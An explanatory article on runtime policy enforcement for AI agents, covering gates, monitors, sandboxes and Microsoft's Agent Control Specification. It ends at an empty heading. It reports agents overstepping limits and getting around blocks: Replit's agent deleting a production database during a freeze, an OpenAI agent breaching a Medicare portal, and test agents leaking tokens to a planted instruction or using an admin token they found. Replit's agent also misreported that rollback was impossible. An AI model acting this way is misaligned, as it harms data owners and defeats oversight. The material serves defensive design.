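# Runtime policy enforcement for AI agents: deciding whether an action may run before it runs

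## What is a pending action, and what decides whether it runs?

Runtime policy enforcement for AI agents is a form of access control. Before an agent's proposed action takes effect, software checks it against a policy, the rules or written criteria by which the agent's owners want its actions judged. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop: it proposes an action, sees the result and continues until the task is done. Companies give agents tools that read files, run commands and call outside services, so a mistake by the model can delete a directory or send a payment, not just produce a wrong sentence as a chatbot's would. Much of the theory comes from computer security and is about fifty years old, and it fits agents in most respects but not all.

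### The agent loop

A language model produces only text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function, command or outside service and gives the arguments. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, reads the request, carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. Until the harness carries it out, the call is a pending action. It has not yet had any effect, such as deleting a file or moving money, and the harness can still stop it.

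*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) sets out one such loop line by line, for an open-source harness of the same name. The harness builds the model's input from the user's request, the state of the session and the list of available tools. If the model's answer contains no tool calls, it is the final response and the turn ends. Otherwise the harness puts each call into a standard form, with an identifier, a tool name and decoded arguments, and sends malformed calls back to the model as errors. It then decides on each remaining call and records the decision. If it refuses a call, it sends the model a message saying so. If a call needs confirmation, it asks the host application, the program that contains the harness, to approve or reject it. The harness executes the approved calls only after it has gone through every call in the batch. It then cleans up the results, adds them to the model's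 input and repeats the loop, up to a fixed number of rounds.

The model receives any refusal and can propose another action, so a denial blocks one action without ending the task. The harness updates its state only after the whole batch has run, so it checks two payments proposed together against the same state, which includes neither payment.

Jin and colleagues treat the language model as unreliable but not malicious. It may misunderstand the policy or follow hostile text in a document it reads. They trust the harness and the operating system, and they claim no formal guarantee of safety. They also do not treat natural-language instructions as a security boundary. An instruction in the prompt may make bad proposals less common, and a log may record afterwards that one ran, but neither can stop a pending action.

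### A payment of $12,400

Suppose an accounts agent working for a company employee proposes to pay $12,400 to a supplier whose bank details changed that morning. Company policy requires a person's consent before any payment above $10,000 goes out.

The model writes a tool call that names the payment tool and gives the supplier, the account number and the amount. An *enforcement point*, the component that intercepts a pending action and can prevent it from running, catches the call before it reaches the bank. In this example the enforcement point sits in the harness, but it can sit elsewhere. It then attaches the identity of the agent and of the employee the agent acts for. This step, called attribution, is necessary because the company cannot check an order against anyone's authority without knowing whose order it is.

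The enforcement point passes all this to a *decision point*, the component that evaluates the action against policy and returns one of three outcomes. Allow runs the action, deny refuses it, and hold suspends it until someone or something else decides. The amount exceeds $10,000 and nobody has consented, so the outcome is hold. If a manager looks at the payment and consents, the enforcement point releases the call with the same supplier, account and amount that the manager saw, and the bank executes it. The harness then completes the record, which contains the proposal, the attribution, the decision, the manager's consent and the bank's reply. Jin and colleagues formally require that, for every executed call, the trace contain a decision event, then a start event, then an event for completion or failure.

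The amount alone triggered the hold. The rule doesn't check when the bank details changed, although that is what would worry an accountant, so a $9,400 payment to the same new account would have gone out without a hold.

### Enforcement point and decision point

The terms "enforcement point" and "decision point" come from network engineering. They appear in *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control*, a 1997 draft from the IETF, the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, and in the finished document of the same name (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000). Both versions deal with a router that receives a request to reserve bandwidth and has to find out whether the requester may have it. The enforcement point is in the router. The decision point may be there too, or on a remote server that holds the policy for a whole network. If it is on a server, the router sends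 a request there and accepts or refuses the reservation according to the decision it gets back.

That framework requires the enforcement point to contact the decision point even when a request carries no policy information, so that nobody can escape the check by leaving the information out. The same requirement applies to agents, so a payment call with no identifiable employee behind it should still go to the decision point.

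Separating the two components lets the company change its $10,000 limit in one place, and every enforcement point that consults the decision point will apply the new limit. It also adds a way to fail, so the enforcement point needs a default for when the decision point crashes or does not answer in time. An enforcement point that denies or holds the action in that case *fails closed*.

Many descriptions of the two components follow XACML, a language for writing access policies from the standards consortium OASIS. XACML did not originate the terms. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) itself credits them to earlier joint work by the IETF and an industry group. The standard is more useful here for its account of what a decision needs as input:

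- the *subject*, or who is acting;
- the *action*, or what operation they want to perform;
- the *resource*, or the data, service or component on which they want to perform it;
- the *environment*, or circumstances that do not depend on the other three, such as the time of day.

Deciding whether an action may run based on such properties is called attribute-based access control. In a guide for US federal agencies, Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define it as evaluating attributes of the subject, the object, the requested operation and, in some cases, the environment against policy. A rule can then refer to an employee's role or a payment's amount, so the company need not list every permitted combination of person and account.

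In the example, the subject is the accounts agent acting for the employee, the action is to pay, and the resource is the supplier's account together with the sum to be paid into it. That morning's change of bank details is an attribute of the resource, but the tool call contains only the new account number. To take the change into account, the decision point has to look it up, perhaps in the company's register of suppliers. In XACML, the decision point can get such attribute values during evaluation from a component called a policy information point. The quality of a decision depends on these sources as much as on the rules.

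XACML has no outcome that corresponds to hold. Its decision point returns Permit, Deny, NotApplicable when no policy covers the request, or Indeterminate when evaluation fails with an error. OASIS handles a high-value transaction that needs approval from more than one person by allowing several subjects in one request. Under this design, a payment request without an approver does not get a Permit, and somebody has to resubmit it once the approver's identity can be included. An agent harness that supports hold keeps the original call waiting instead.

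### The decision as a function

Jin and colleagues write the decision as a function of four inputs. With "hold" in place of their word PROMPT, it comes to this:

$$D(t, a, s, P) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{hold}, \text{deny}\}$$

Here $t$ is the tool, $a$ the arguments of the call, $s$ the runtime state, and $P$ the active policy. PROMPT is a hold in which the harness waits for the user or the host application to answer.

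A rule in the policy has four parts, $r = \langle q_n, q_a, q_s, o \rangle$: a condition on the tool's name, a condition on the arguments, a condition on the state, and an outcome. The rule matches a proposed call when all three conditions are true. In the company's rule, $q_n$ would be "the tool is the payment tool", $q_a$ would be "the amount is above 10,000", $q_s$ would place no restriction on the state, and $o$ would be PROMPT. The $12,400 call meets all three conditions, so the rule returns PROMPT.

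Unlike XACML's list, the function has no separate argument for the subject, so the runtime state has to contain the principal, which is the person, agent or service on whose behalf the action would run. Otherwise, $D$ returns the same outcome for the employee, a temp and a stranger who has taken over the session.

The procedure in *Agentao* checks built-in prohibitions and the limits of the current session first, then the rules. If no rule matches, it returns PROMPT for a tool whose description includes a confirmation requirement, and ALLOW for every other tool. Jin and colleagues call the procedure conservative because malformed calls, unknown tools and ambiguous cases fail closed. But a well-formed call to a known tool will still run if no rule covers it and the tool has no confirmation requirement. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, recommended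 the opposite default, which denies access unless a permission allows it. If the company forgot to write its $10,000 rule, and the payment tool had no confirmation requirement, the payment would go through under the default in *Agentao* but not under Saltzer and Schroeder's.

### The reference monitor

The requirement that one component check every access goes back at least to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The US Air Force wanted to share single computers among users with different security clearances, some of whom might be hostile and could run their own programs. Anderson's panel concluded that the system had to limit each program to the data and other programs that its user had authority to use. The component that does this, the *reference monitor*, enforces the authorized relationships between subjects, such as users and programs, and objects, such as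 files and devices. One can picture those relationships as a table with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and the permitted operations in each cell.

Anderson set three requirements for any real mechanism that implements the idea:

1. It must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can alter the check can remove it.
2. The system must always invoke it. If some programs run without the check, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
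3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise nobody has grounds for certifying that it works.

The report illustrates the requirements with a Honeywell computer of the time. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. To read or write data, though, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, and most of the supervisor ran with that restriction suspended, so the machine did not always invoke the check. Treating the supervisor itself as the check would not have met the requirements either, because it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and test attackers had repeatedly broken into it.

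Security engineers call the second requirement *complete mediation*, a term from Saltzer and Schroeder. It means the system must check that every access to every object is authorized.

An agent harness can fail each of the three requirements. If a coding agent has permission to edit the file that contains its own permission rules, the mechanism is not tamper-proof. If the accounts agent can also run shell commands, and a command can reach the bank's payment service, the agent can bypass the check on the payment tool. The size requirement is the hardest to meet. A short program that evaluates rules may be small enough to analyze fully, but a harness with plugins, memory and network clients is much larger, and a language model used as the decision point cannot be completely tested in Anderson's sense. Such a model may still be useful as a filter, but it cannot provide the kind of assurance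 that the reference monitor was meant to give.

### What agents change

Anderson assumed in 1972 that a program might do anything, so his design already allows for unpredictable programs. He also assumed that the system always knew which user each program was acting for, and he left authentication outside the concept. The monitor decides whether that user's program may access a particular object, and it refuses when a hostile user tries to access someone else's files.

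For the accounts agent the answer is yes, because the employee may pay suppliers, the agent holds a valid credential from the employee, and the cell in the table permits the operation. But the payment may still be one that nobody at the company wants.

In ordinary software this gap is narrow, because a programmer wrote the line that makes the payment and decided under what conditions it runs. A valid credential from that program is decent evidence that the company intended a payment of this kind. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain that code in conventional distributed systems fixes which component calls which and keeps the control logic apart from untrusted data, whereas an agent works out its path while it runs, from text that mixes the user's instructions with outside material. The credential on the call to pay $12,400 is equally valid whether the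 call comes from the employee's request, a misread invoice, or a sentence that a fraudster put into an email about new bank details. The last case is prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions.

Zhou and Zhang separate information that may influence a decision from authority to permit one. The email can supply an account number but cannot approve a payment to that account, however it is worded. This distinction is difficult to maintain because information and authority both arrive as text in the model's input. Zhou and Zhang add that permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next, so the agent's right to read the supplier's record does not include a right to send money based on it. Permission can also become outdated. If the manager consents at ten o'clock and the bank details change again at eleven, a payment still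 in the queue no longer matches what she approved.

Complete mediation also becomes harder because one action by an agent may trigger effects in other tools, in outside services, and in agents to which it has delegated part of the work. A check on the first call may not cover any of these effects.

Deciding whether an agent's action may run therefore requires the caller's identity, the tool's name, the arguments, the circumstances and some account of where the request came from. Even with all of this, the $10,000 rule does not determine whether the employee wanted this payment. It only requires that a person be asked when the amount is large, so smaller payments run without that check.

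## What separates control from observability?

When the $9,400 payment slips under the company's limit, the harness still logs the call, a monitoring service may detect the new account number, and someone in accounts may read about it that afternoon. This is *observability*, which means recording and reporting what an agent does without the power to prevent it. People easily mistake it for control because a monitor and an enforcement point can check the same calls against the same rules, and a dashboard shows the same "violation" whether or not the money left the bank.

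### Three tests

A mechanism controls an action only if it passes three tests:

1. *Timing*: the decision comes before the effect.
2. *Dependence*: the action cannot proceed without the decision.
3. *Refusal*: a decision of "no" changes what happens.

The effect is whatever the policy exists to prevent, such as a bank transferring money or a confidential file's contents entering the model's input.

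| Mechanism | Decision before effect? | Action depends on it? | Refusal changes what happens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace logging | No decision at all | No | No |
| Alert to a person | Rarely | No | No |
| Gate in dry-run mode | Yes | Yes, if the call waits for it | No |
| Killing the process after detection | Only for later actions | No | Only for later actions |
| Instruction in the prompt | Only if the model considers it | No | Only if the model declines |
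| Blocking check | Yes | Yes, if it fails closed and has no path around it | Yes |

A trace records each call in a run, along with its arguments and result. A harness can write part of the trace before a call executes, but writing the entry does not check whether the call should be allowed. Some systems refuse to run a call if they cannot write its record, but that rule alone would not stop a suspicious payment that was logged successfully.

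An alert adds a judgement, since someone wrote a rule for what deserves attention. But it doesn't pause the action for review, so a payment goes ahead whether or not anyone reads the alert.

*Dry-run mode* is the easiest of the six to mistake for control. The gate intercepts each call, evaluates it against the full policy, and records the outcome it would have returned, but then lets the call run. Every component from the previous section is working, and an administrator may see a long list of "denied" payments that were in fact sent.

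Killing a process can limit damage that takes time. Suppose an agent starts deleting 10,000 customer records at 100 a second, and a monitor kills it after 20 seconds. The company loses 2,000 records and keeps 8,000. A slower monitor would have saved fewer, because the deletions didn't need permission to run.

An instruction in the prompt works earlier than any of these. If the model follows it, the model doesn't make the dangerous call, but if the model overlooks or misreads it, the harness receives the call and executes it like any other. Where the instruction sits matters more than the language it is in. The same sentence can be used to block actions if a separate model checks each pending action against it, as with Google's semantic policies, although that model may judge badly.

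During an outage, even a blocking check passes the dependence test only if it fails closed. It never passes for payments that the agent can make from a shell.

### Why the alert comes too late

Suppose a monitoring rule flags any payment to an account that a supplier changed within the past day. The one-day window is an assumption.

| Time after the proposal | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The model finishes the tool call for $9,400 |
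| 0.02 s | The harness sends it to the bank |
| 0.8 s | The bank transfers the money |
| 5 s | The monitoring service receives the log entry |
| 35 s | The rule matches and the service sends an alert |
| 4 min | An accountant opens the alert |
| 6 min | She revokes the agent's credential |

The alert can prevent the payment only if

$$t_{\text{collect}} + t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{read}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{effect}}$$

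Here the left side is 360 seconds and the right side is 0.8 seconds. Faster software would not help much, because most of the delay comes from the accountant. Even an alert sent the instant the model finished writing would give her less than a second to respond.

If the bank sent payments in a batch at five o'clock, she would have time to cancel, but the payment would still go out if she were at lunch and didn't respond. With a hold, the payment would go out only if she approved it. Moving the same rule, unchanged, from the monitoring service to the enforcement point would turn it from an alert into a control, because it could look up the supplier's record before the harness contacted the bank.

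### How many written rules could a control enforce?

Developers who use coding agents write a lot of security policy as instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a file named CLAUDE.md, where they can put instructions such as "never run npm publish" (the command that releases a software package to the public). They can also write the same restriction as a permission rule, which, unlike the instruction, can stop the command before it runs. A *deny* rule blocks a matching command, and an *ask* rule holds it for the user's approval.

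Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, measured how many security rules in CLAUDE.md files had a matching built-in control in Claude Code. Yan collected files from 481 public repositories and extracted 4,661 lines or sentences containing words such as "must", "never" or "only". A language model labelled 870 of them as security rules and 144 of those as having a matching control. A control counted as a match only if it covered the rule's action, its target, the condition that makes the action wrong, and whoever must approve it. For example, "Do not run rails credentials" has a match because a deny rule can block that exact command. Permission rules inspect commands and file paths but cannot read what a commit contains, so "Never commit secrets or tokens" has no match.

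The model's labels put the share with a match at 16.6%. Two security practitioners then labelled 180 of the extracted segments without seeing the model's answers or each other's. After they settled their disagreements, and with weights to make the sample represent the whole set, the estimate fell to 4.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 6.7%. The practitioners accepted only 35% of the model's matches, though it missed none that they accepted. It had also found only 67.2% of the security rules among the candidates, and 89.4% of those it labelled as security rules were correct. Those error rates reproduce the lower figure:

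$$\frac{144 \times 0.350}{870 \times 0.894 / 0.672} \approx \frac{50.4}{1157} \approx 4.4\%$$

The model typically erred by basing its answer on a command that a permission rule could block, without accounting for the rest of the sentence. For example, "Run npm publish only when cutting a release" names a command, but a deny rule would also block it during releases.

Other people following the same guide would probably get a figure close to 4.4%, since the practitioners agreed on 111 of the 115 rules that both considered security-related. The guide matters more than who applies it. One practitioner, coding more loosely, got 14.3%, so Yan gives a range of about 4% to 16%. The search for rule words also missed about a third of the security rules in a separate check of 50 complete files. The missed rules were mostly phrased as flat statements or split across lines, and nobody knows whether they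 have matches at the same rate. The files came from a relevance-ranked GitHub search, and 58% of the repositories had no stars, so large established projects may differ.

Some of the other 95.6% of rules could still be enforced with *hooks*, scripts that developers can attach to run before a tool call. For example, a hook could scan a commit for secrets. Yan excluded hooks because they require code or rely on another model's judgement. Yan also did not check whether developers had switched on the controls that do exist, or whether the agent obeyed the prose. The estimate covers only what developers can enforce through settings alone, which is a small share of the rules. Some rules beginning with "never" or "only" have a matching control, but many of each kind do not, and nothing in the file shows which ones do.

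### Four agents and one rules file

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested a rules file and a blocking check in the same experiment. Four coding agents worked on small programs in payments, insurance claims, scheduling and access control. Some repositories had no rules file, some had a 278-word file of security and coding rules, and others had a neutral file of similar length. Dhuri deposited the hypotheses and analysis code beforehand and switched off the agents' own permission prompts so they would not mask the file's effect.

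Three of the agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model) also faced four temptations. In the first, a service refused a request, but an old route marked "do not use" would have completed the job. In the second, a powerful access token was in a file beside a documented route for destroying data. The third was a planted instruction to send the agent's token to an outside address, and the fourth was a file recommending an invented software package. Each agent faced each temptation in five repositories under each of the three file conditions, for 15 runs per combination of agent and temptation.

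For the three temptations that involved network requests, Dhuri built a gate between the agent and a mock service. The gate used no language model. It compared each request with a fixed list of forbidden ones, and blocked and logged any match.

| File | Gate | Runs | Runs with a forbidden request | Runs in which one reached the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | On | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| Rules file | On | 45 | 2 | 0 |
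| Neutral file | Off | 45 | 7 | 7 |

The service itself refused the requests in three of the seven ungated runs. In two others, the agent sent its token to the planted address. OpenCode made all five attempts behind the gate and six of the seven ungated ones.

Dhuri planned to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without the gate, but because of an error, the script ran them only with it. The zeros in the table are therefore due to the gate, and nobody knows how often agents with the rules file would have got through without it. Three attempts against two is no evidence of a difference, and each cell had only 15 runs, fewer than the 20 the registered plan required for any verdict. Blocking was also easy in this test, because Dhuri had built the temptations and could list every forbidden request in advance.

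One run shows that an agent can read a rule without following it. With the rules file present, OpenCode sent seven requests to the destructive route, one of them with an administrator's token from a backup file. The gate refused all seven. In its final message, the agent noted that under the rules file, a destructive call needed confirmation from a second operator, which it did not have.

The file probably changed some behaviour. At the destructive boundary, OpenCode used an access token it had found in all five of its runs without the file. When the file was present, the token did not reach the service in any run, though the gate blocked one attempt. Yan cites similar evidence from an earlier review, in which removing one sentence about the agent's permitted scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%. An instruction's effect also depends on the agent. Dhuri's file included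 an instruction to protect against processing the same request twice. Codex CLI applied it to parts of the program that the task had not mentioned, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points with the same instruction.

### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin posted on X that Replit's coding agent had deleted the live production database of an application he was building with it. The agent did this even though he had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change without his permission.

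The session had recorded Lemkin's instruction, the agent's actions, and its later admission that it had acted against the instruction. Lemkin learned of the deletion from the agent's messages after the data was gone. The agent also told him that he could not roll the database back. He tried it and the rollback worked, so the loss was temporary, but a backup can only restore data after a deletion, not prevent the deletion.

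The freeze existed only as text in the model's input. The agent still had access to the production database, which had no way to detect the freeze. Either of two controls could have blocked the deletion. The first is a credential that reaches only a development copy. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was automatically separating development and production databases. The second is a rule at an enforcement point that denies every change to production while a freeze is in force. In the previous section's notation, the freeze belongs in $q_s$, the rule's condition on the state, where the harness can check it without relying on the model.

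### The Medicare portal, June 2026

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an agent in an internal OpenAI evaluation was researching public spending on medicine. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

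| Australian Eastern time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia's staff see the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

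According to OpenAI's email, the agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

OpenAI had a record of the run from the first day, but its staff learned what was in it only when they went back through billions of evaluation and training runs. The company told ITPro that it had spent the time between discovery and notification validating and investigating the facts (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long' to reveal agents*). The Australian side had less information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October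 that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why its own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Albanese said the agent found a way around blocks that were telling it "no", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. In terms of the three tests, the portal checked one route to the files but left a second unguarded, so access did not depend on the check. Repairing the server would have closed the second route.

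OpenAI could also have refused the action, because the agent's requests passed through its systems before reaching the portal. A list of permitted websites might not have been enough, since looking up statistics on that portal was a reasonable way to do the task. The gate would have had to inspect the requests and detect an instruction to the server inside what looked like a query for a report. A cruder rule that paused the run as soon as a site refused access, and let a person decide whether to continue, might have worked better.

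Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now uses real-time monitoring when it tests models in training, and that an alarm goes off if they misuse the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, with this monitoring, the company notified the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours. Cutting the delay from 83 days to two is a large improvement for the people who have to repair the damage, but the alarm did not prevent the hack.

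### What observability is good for

The Medicare breach came to light because OpenAI had kept its records. The company's wider review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than $500,000 a day, and it has led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organisations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review of agent tests reaches back to November 2025. A gate applies the policy in force when the call arrives, but investigators can use stored records to ask questions that nobody had thought of at the time.

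People who review the logs can also see patterns across calls. Ten payments of $9,400 to the same new account each pass the $10,000 rule, and only someone looking at all ten would suspect a fraudster who knows the limit. A gate can keep a running total, but somebody first has to notice the pattern and write the rule. The logs also serve as evidence in a dispute, which is one reason some laws require logging.

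The quality of that evidence depends on what the record contains. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) list what an auditor needs to reach a defensible verdict on a past action: the action, its context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and some guarantee that nobody has altered the record. They also prove that if a policy depends on information the record format omits, nobody can tell from the record whether an action complied, however many events the record contains. For example, if a log has no field for the approver, an auditor cannot tell from it whether a manager consented to the $12,400 payment.

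Enforcement improves records mainly because the gate must identify who consented before it releases the payment, and it can then record that information. The gate can also record attempted actions that never ran. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, meets a policy block, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. A log that holds only the sent email would leave out the block, the change and the approval. In Dhuri's experiment, too, the blocked requests appeared in the gate's log but not in the service's.

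A gate reliably records which agent made a call, but often not the chain of people and other agents behind it, which makes responsibility hard to assign. For cases where logs are missing altogether, Nian and colleagues report some success in using statistical signals planted during generation to recover which agent wrote which part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. It cannot establish whether an action complied with policy or repair a record that someone has changed.

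Nian and colleagues cite measurements from Aegis, a system that can allow, deny or hold each tool call, to show that a gate with good records is practical. Aegis signs each record and links it cryptographically to the one before, so later changes are detectable. It blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 consecutive interceptions, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to produce its next step, so the delay hardly matters unless a call has to wait for a person.

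The speed figures are more convincing than the accuracy figures. The 48 attacks were curated, and even a perfect score on a random sample of that size would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%. The harmless calls were simple ones, such as database queries and file reads. At the same 1.2% rate, a company whose agents make 10,000 harmless calls a day would have 120 of them refused or held.

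In dry-run mode, a company can run a new policy for a few weeks without enforcing it, have people read the denials it would have issued, and correct the rules that catch ordinary work. Reviewers should also sample the calls the policy would have allowed, to find any it should have blocked. They can't learn from a dry run how agents respond to a refusal, because no agent receives one. In Dhuri's experiment, an agent that met a gate tried seven times. In dry-run mode, its first forbidden request would have reached the service, and the rest of the run would have been different.

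## Where can a pending action still be stopped?

When an agent makes a payment, the model's tool call passes through several pieces of software before the money leaves the bank, and a company can put a blocking check in any of them. A check close to the model can use more information about why the agent requested the action, while one close to the point where the action takes effect can use better information about what will actually happen and leaves fewer ways to bypass it.

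### From the harness to the operating system

The nearest place to stop a pending action is the harness, where a hook can run before each tool call. Most agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build harnesses, have an extension point for this. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source set of controls for agents, attaches to the callback handlers of one framework, the plugin system of another and the middleware of a third, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* (2026). A hook has access to the tool's name, the arguments, the user's request and everything the agent has read so far, but not to what a program does once it is running.

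Many tools now run outside the harness, in separate programs that the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for listing and calling tools that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The application that hosts the agent contains MCP clients, which connect to MCP servers (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, *AgentBound*, 2025). A client first fetches a list of the server's tools. When the model calls one, the client sends a structured message to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result. The server may be on the same machine or across a network. It also holds the passwords and keys for the databases and services behind it, so the agent doesn't need them (*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, 2026).

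Since every MCP call is a message in the same format, a company can route all of them through a gateway, which reads each message and can refuse to pass it on. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends gateways for central governance, together with inline policy checks and sandboxes. A gateway can cover agents built on different frameworks, but calls to tools built into the harness, such as a shell, don't pass through it, and it usually doesn't receive the conversation. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) puts a similar guard in the host application. Its designers wanted their agent to use Google's mail, calendar and file servers without giving the model every tool on them, since one might delete a mailbox. The guard connects only to servers whose identity it has verified, and calls only the tools the operator authorized beforehand.

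The bank's payment service is the last program that can refuse a payment. A check there covers payments from the payment tool, a shell command or another agent, but it can check only what the request contains. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to one recipient. If the system turns that permission into a general credential to send mail, the mail service will correctly accept the credential and deliver anything to anyone. The mail service, or something that runs before it, has to check the recipient and content.

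The operating system's kernel, which controls files, processes and network connections, can enforce a sandbox around the agent's programs. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes the one in Codex. Every command that Codex starts, including version-control tools, package managers and test runners, inherits the sandbox's limits. A command that needs to exceed them goes to an approval step. A sandbox can block all connections to the bank's server, but if it allows the connection, it cannot distinguish a $9,400 payment from a $12,400 one.

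| Place of the check | What it can see | What it cannot see | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the harness | Tool, arguments, user, conversation | What a program does after it starts | Any call that goes through the harness |
| MCP gateway | Server, tool, arguments, result | Built-in tools; usually the conversation | Calls to the servers behind it |
| Receiving service | Credential, operation, its own records | The user's intent; restrictions lost on the way | Any effect in that service, by any route |
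| Operating-system sandbox | Files, processes, connections | The purpose of a request, and usually its content | File changes, processes and connections outside the limits |

### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

A company that uses several frameworks has to write the same hook several times, and its security team has no single place to read the rules. In June, Microsoft (2026) announced the Agent Control Specification (ACS), a part of its toolkit meant to work with any framework. Users write the rules, and ACS specifies when the host requests a decision, what the host sends, and which answers can come back. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* calls the host the enforcement point and ACS the decision point.

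Microsoft defines eight interception points. The last column below follows from where each one falls in the agent loop.

| Interception point | What the policy examines | What a denial can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Configuration and environment | The whole session |
| `input` | The user's message | The model reading it |
| `pre_model_call` | Everything about to go to the model | Sending it |
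| `post_model_call` | The model's answer | Any action based on the answer |
| `pre_tool_call` | Tool name and arguments | The tool call |
| `post_tool_call` | The tool's result | The result reaching the model |
| `output` | The final response | The response leaving the agent |
| `agent_shutdown` | Conditions at the end of the session | Nothing; this point serves logging and audit |

The $10,000 rule belongs at `pre_tool_call`, because the money has already gone by `post_tool_call`. A denial at `post_tool_call` can still keep a confidential document out of the model's input.

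At each point, the policy engine receives an input with up to five parts:

- `intervention_point` identifies the point in the loop;
- `policy_target` contains what the policy is to judge, such as the payment's arguments;
- `snapshot` contains the wider context that the host supplies, such as the user's role, earlier tool calls and approvals;
- `annotations` contains findings from classifiers, language models or other services that ran before the policy;
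- `tool` gives the tool's name, clearance level and security labels.

A file called a manifest connects each interception point to a policy. In Microsoft's example, an email agent must not write to anyone outside the company. The manifest attaches one policy, written in the rule language Rego, to `pre_tool_call` for the email tool. When a Python host and a Node host load the same manifest and submit the same message to an outside address, the policy denies both.

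A verdict can be allow, warn, deny or escalate, and it can also include an instruction for the host to redact data. Escalate corresponds to hold. Warn presumably lets the action run with a notice attached, which would make it closer to an alert than to a control.

ACS keeps nothing in memory between calls. A limit on the day's total payments works only if the host includes the earlier payments in the snapshot. If the host leaves one out, even a correct rule will give a wrong answer. Microsoft describes ACS as deterministic, which is true for a given input, but a language model may annotate two identical payments differently, and the verdicts may then differ too.

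ACS fails closed when the policy, the evidence or the processing of the verdict fails. This protects against errors inside ACS, but not against a host that never requests a decision or continues after an error, because only the host can stop the action.

The specification is new, and Microsoft's example manifest from June 2026 is numbered 0.3.1-beta. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* describes it as a public preview and the policy layer of version 5.0 of the toolkit, and warns that details may change before general release. CrewAI, which makes one of the larger frameworks, has declared its support. The security company Geordie says its product can import and export policies in ACS formats, and Aviatrix's *Containment Plugin for Microsoft Agent Control Specification* offers to compile an ACS policy into network firewall rules. These companies have products to sell, and their statements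 don't show how many working agents ACS governs.

### One approved call, many effects

One tool call may lead to hundreds of operating system events, but a check on tool calls covers only the call itself. Suppose the accounts agent asks to run the company's month-end script, and the hook allows it. The script starts a program that reads the ledger, and that program starts another, which contacts the bank. The hook doesn't send either launch to the decision point, because neither is a tool call. Reading the script beforehand helps if it is short and self-contained, but what many scripts do depends on files or web pages they read while running.

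Lists of harmless commands have a similar weakness, because a command's effects can depend on its options and on settings in the folder where it runs. In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) ran 74 scripted attacks on a small software project and tested after each one whether the attacker had reached the goal. An allowlist of tools and commands let 66 succeed. Commey then ran the agent's commands inside a sandbox modelled on those in deployed coding agents, and 56 still succeeded. The sandbox let programs read any file and did not confine the agent's own process. All eight attacks that left a file for the developer's tools to run after the session succeeded, because those tools ran outside the sandbox.

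Commey built the attacks around known gaps, so the 56 successes are not an estimate of how often an ordinary attack would succeed. But the suite includes replays of ten incidents that security researchers disclosed in 2025 and 2026. The allowlist alone stopped none of them, and the allowlist and sandbox together stopped four.

An agent can sometimes avoid a check by using another ordinary tool. When Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, forbade a web-browsing agent to open a particular site, the agent typed a query into a search engine and clicked the result. A developer could block that route too, but a browser offers too many ways to reach a page to list them all.

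### Confining tool servers and browsers

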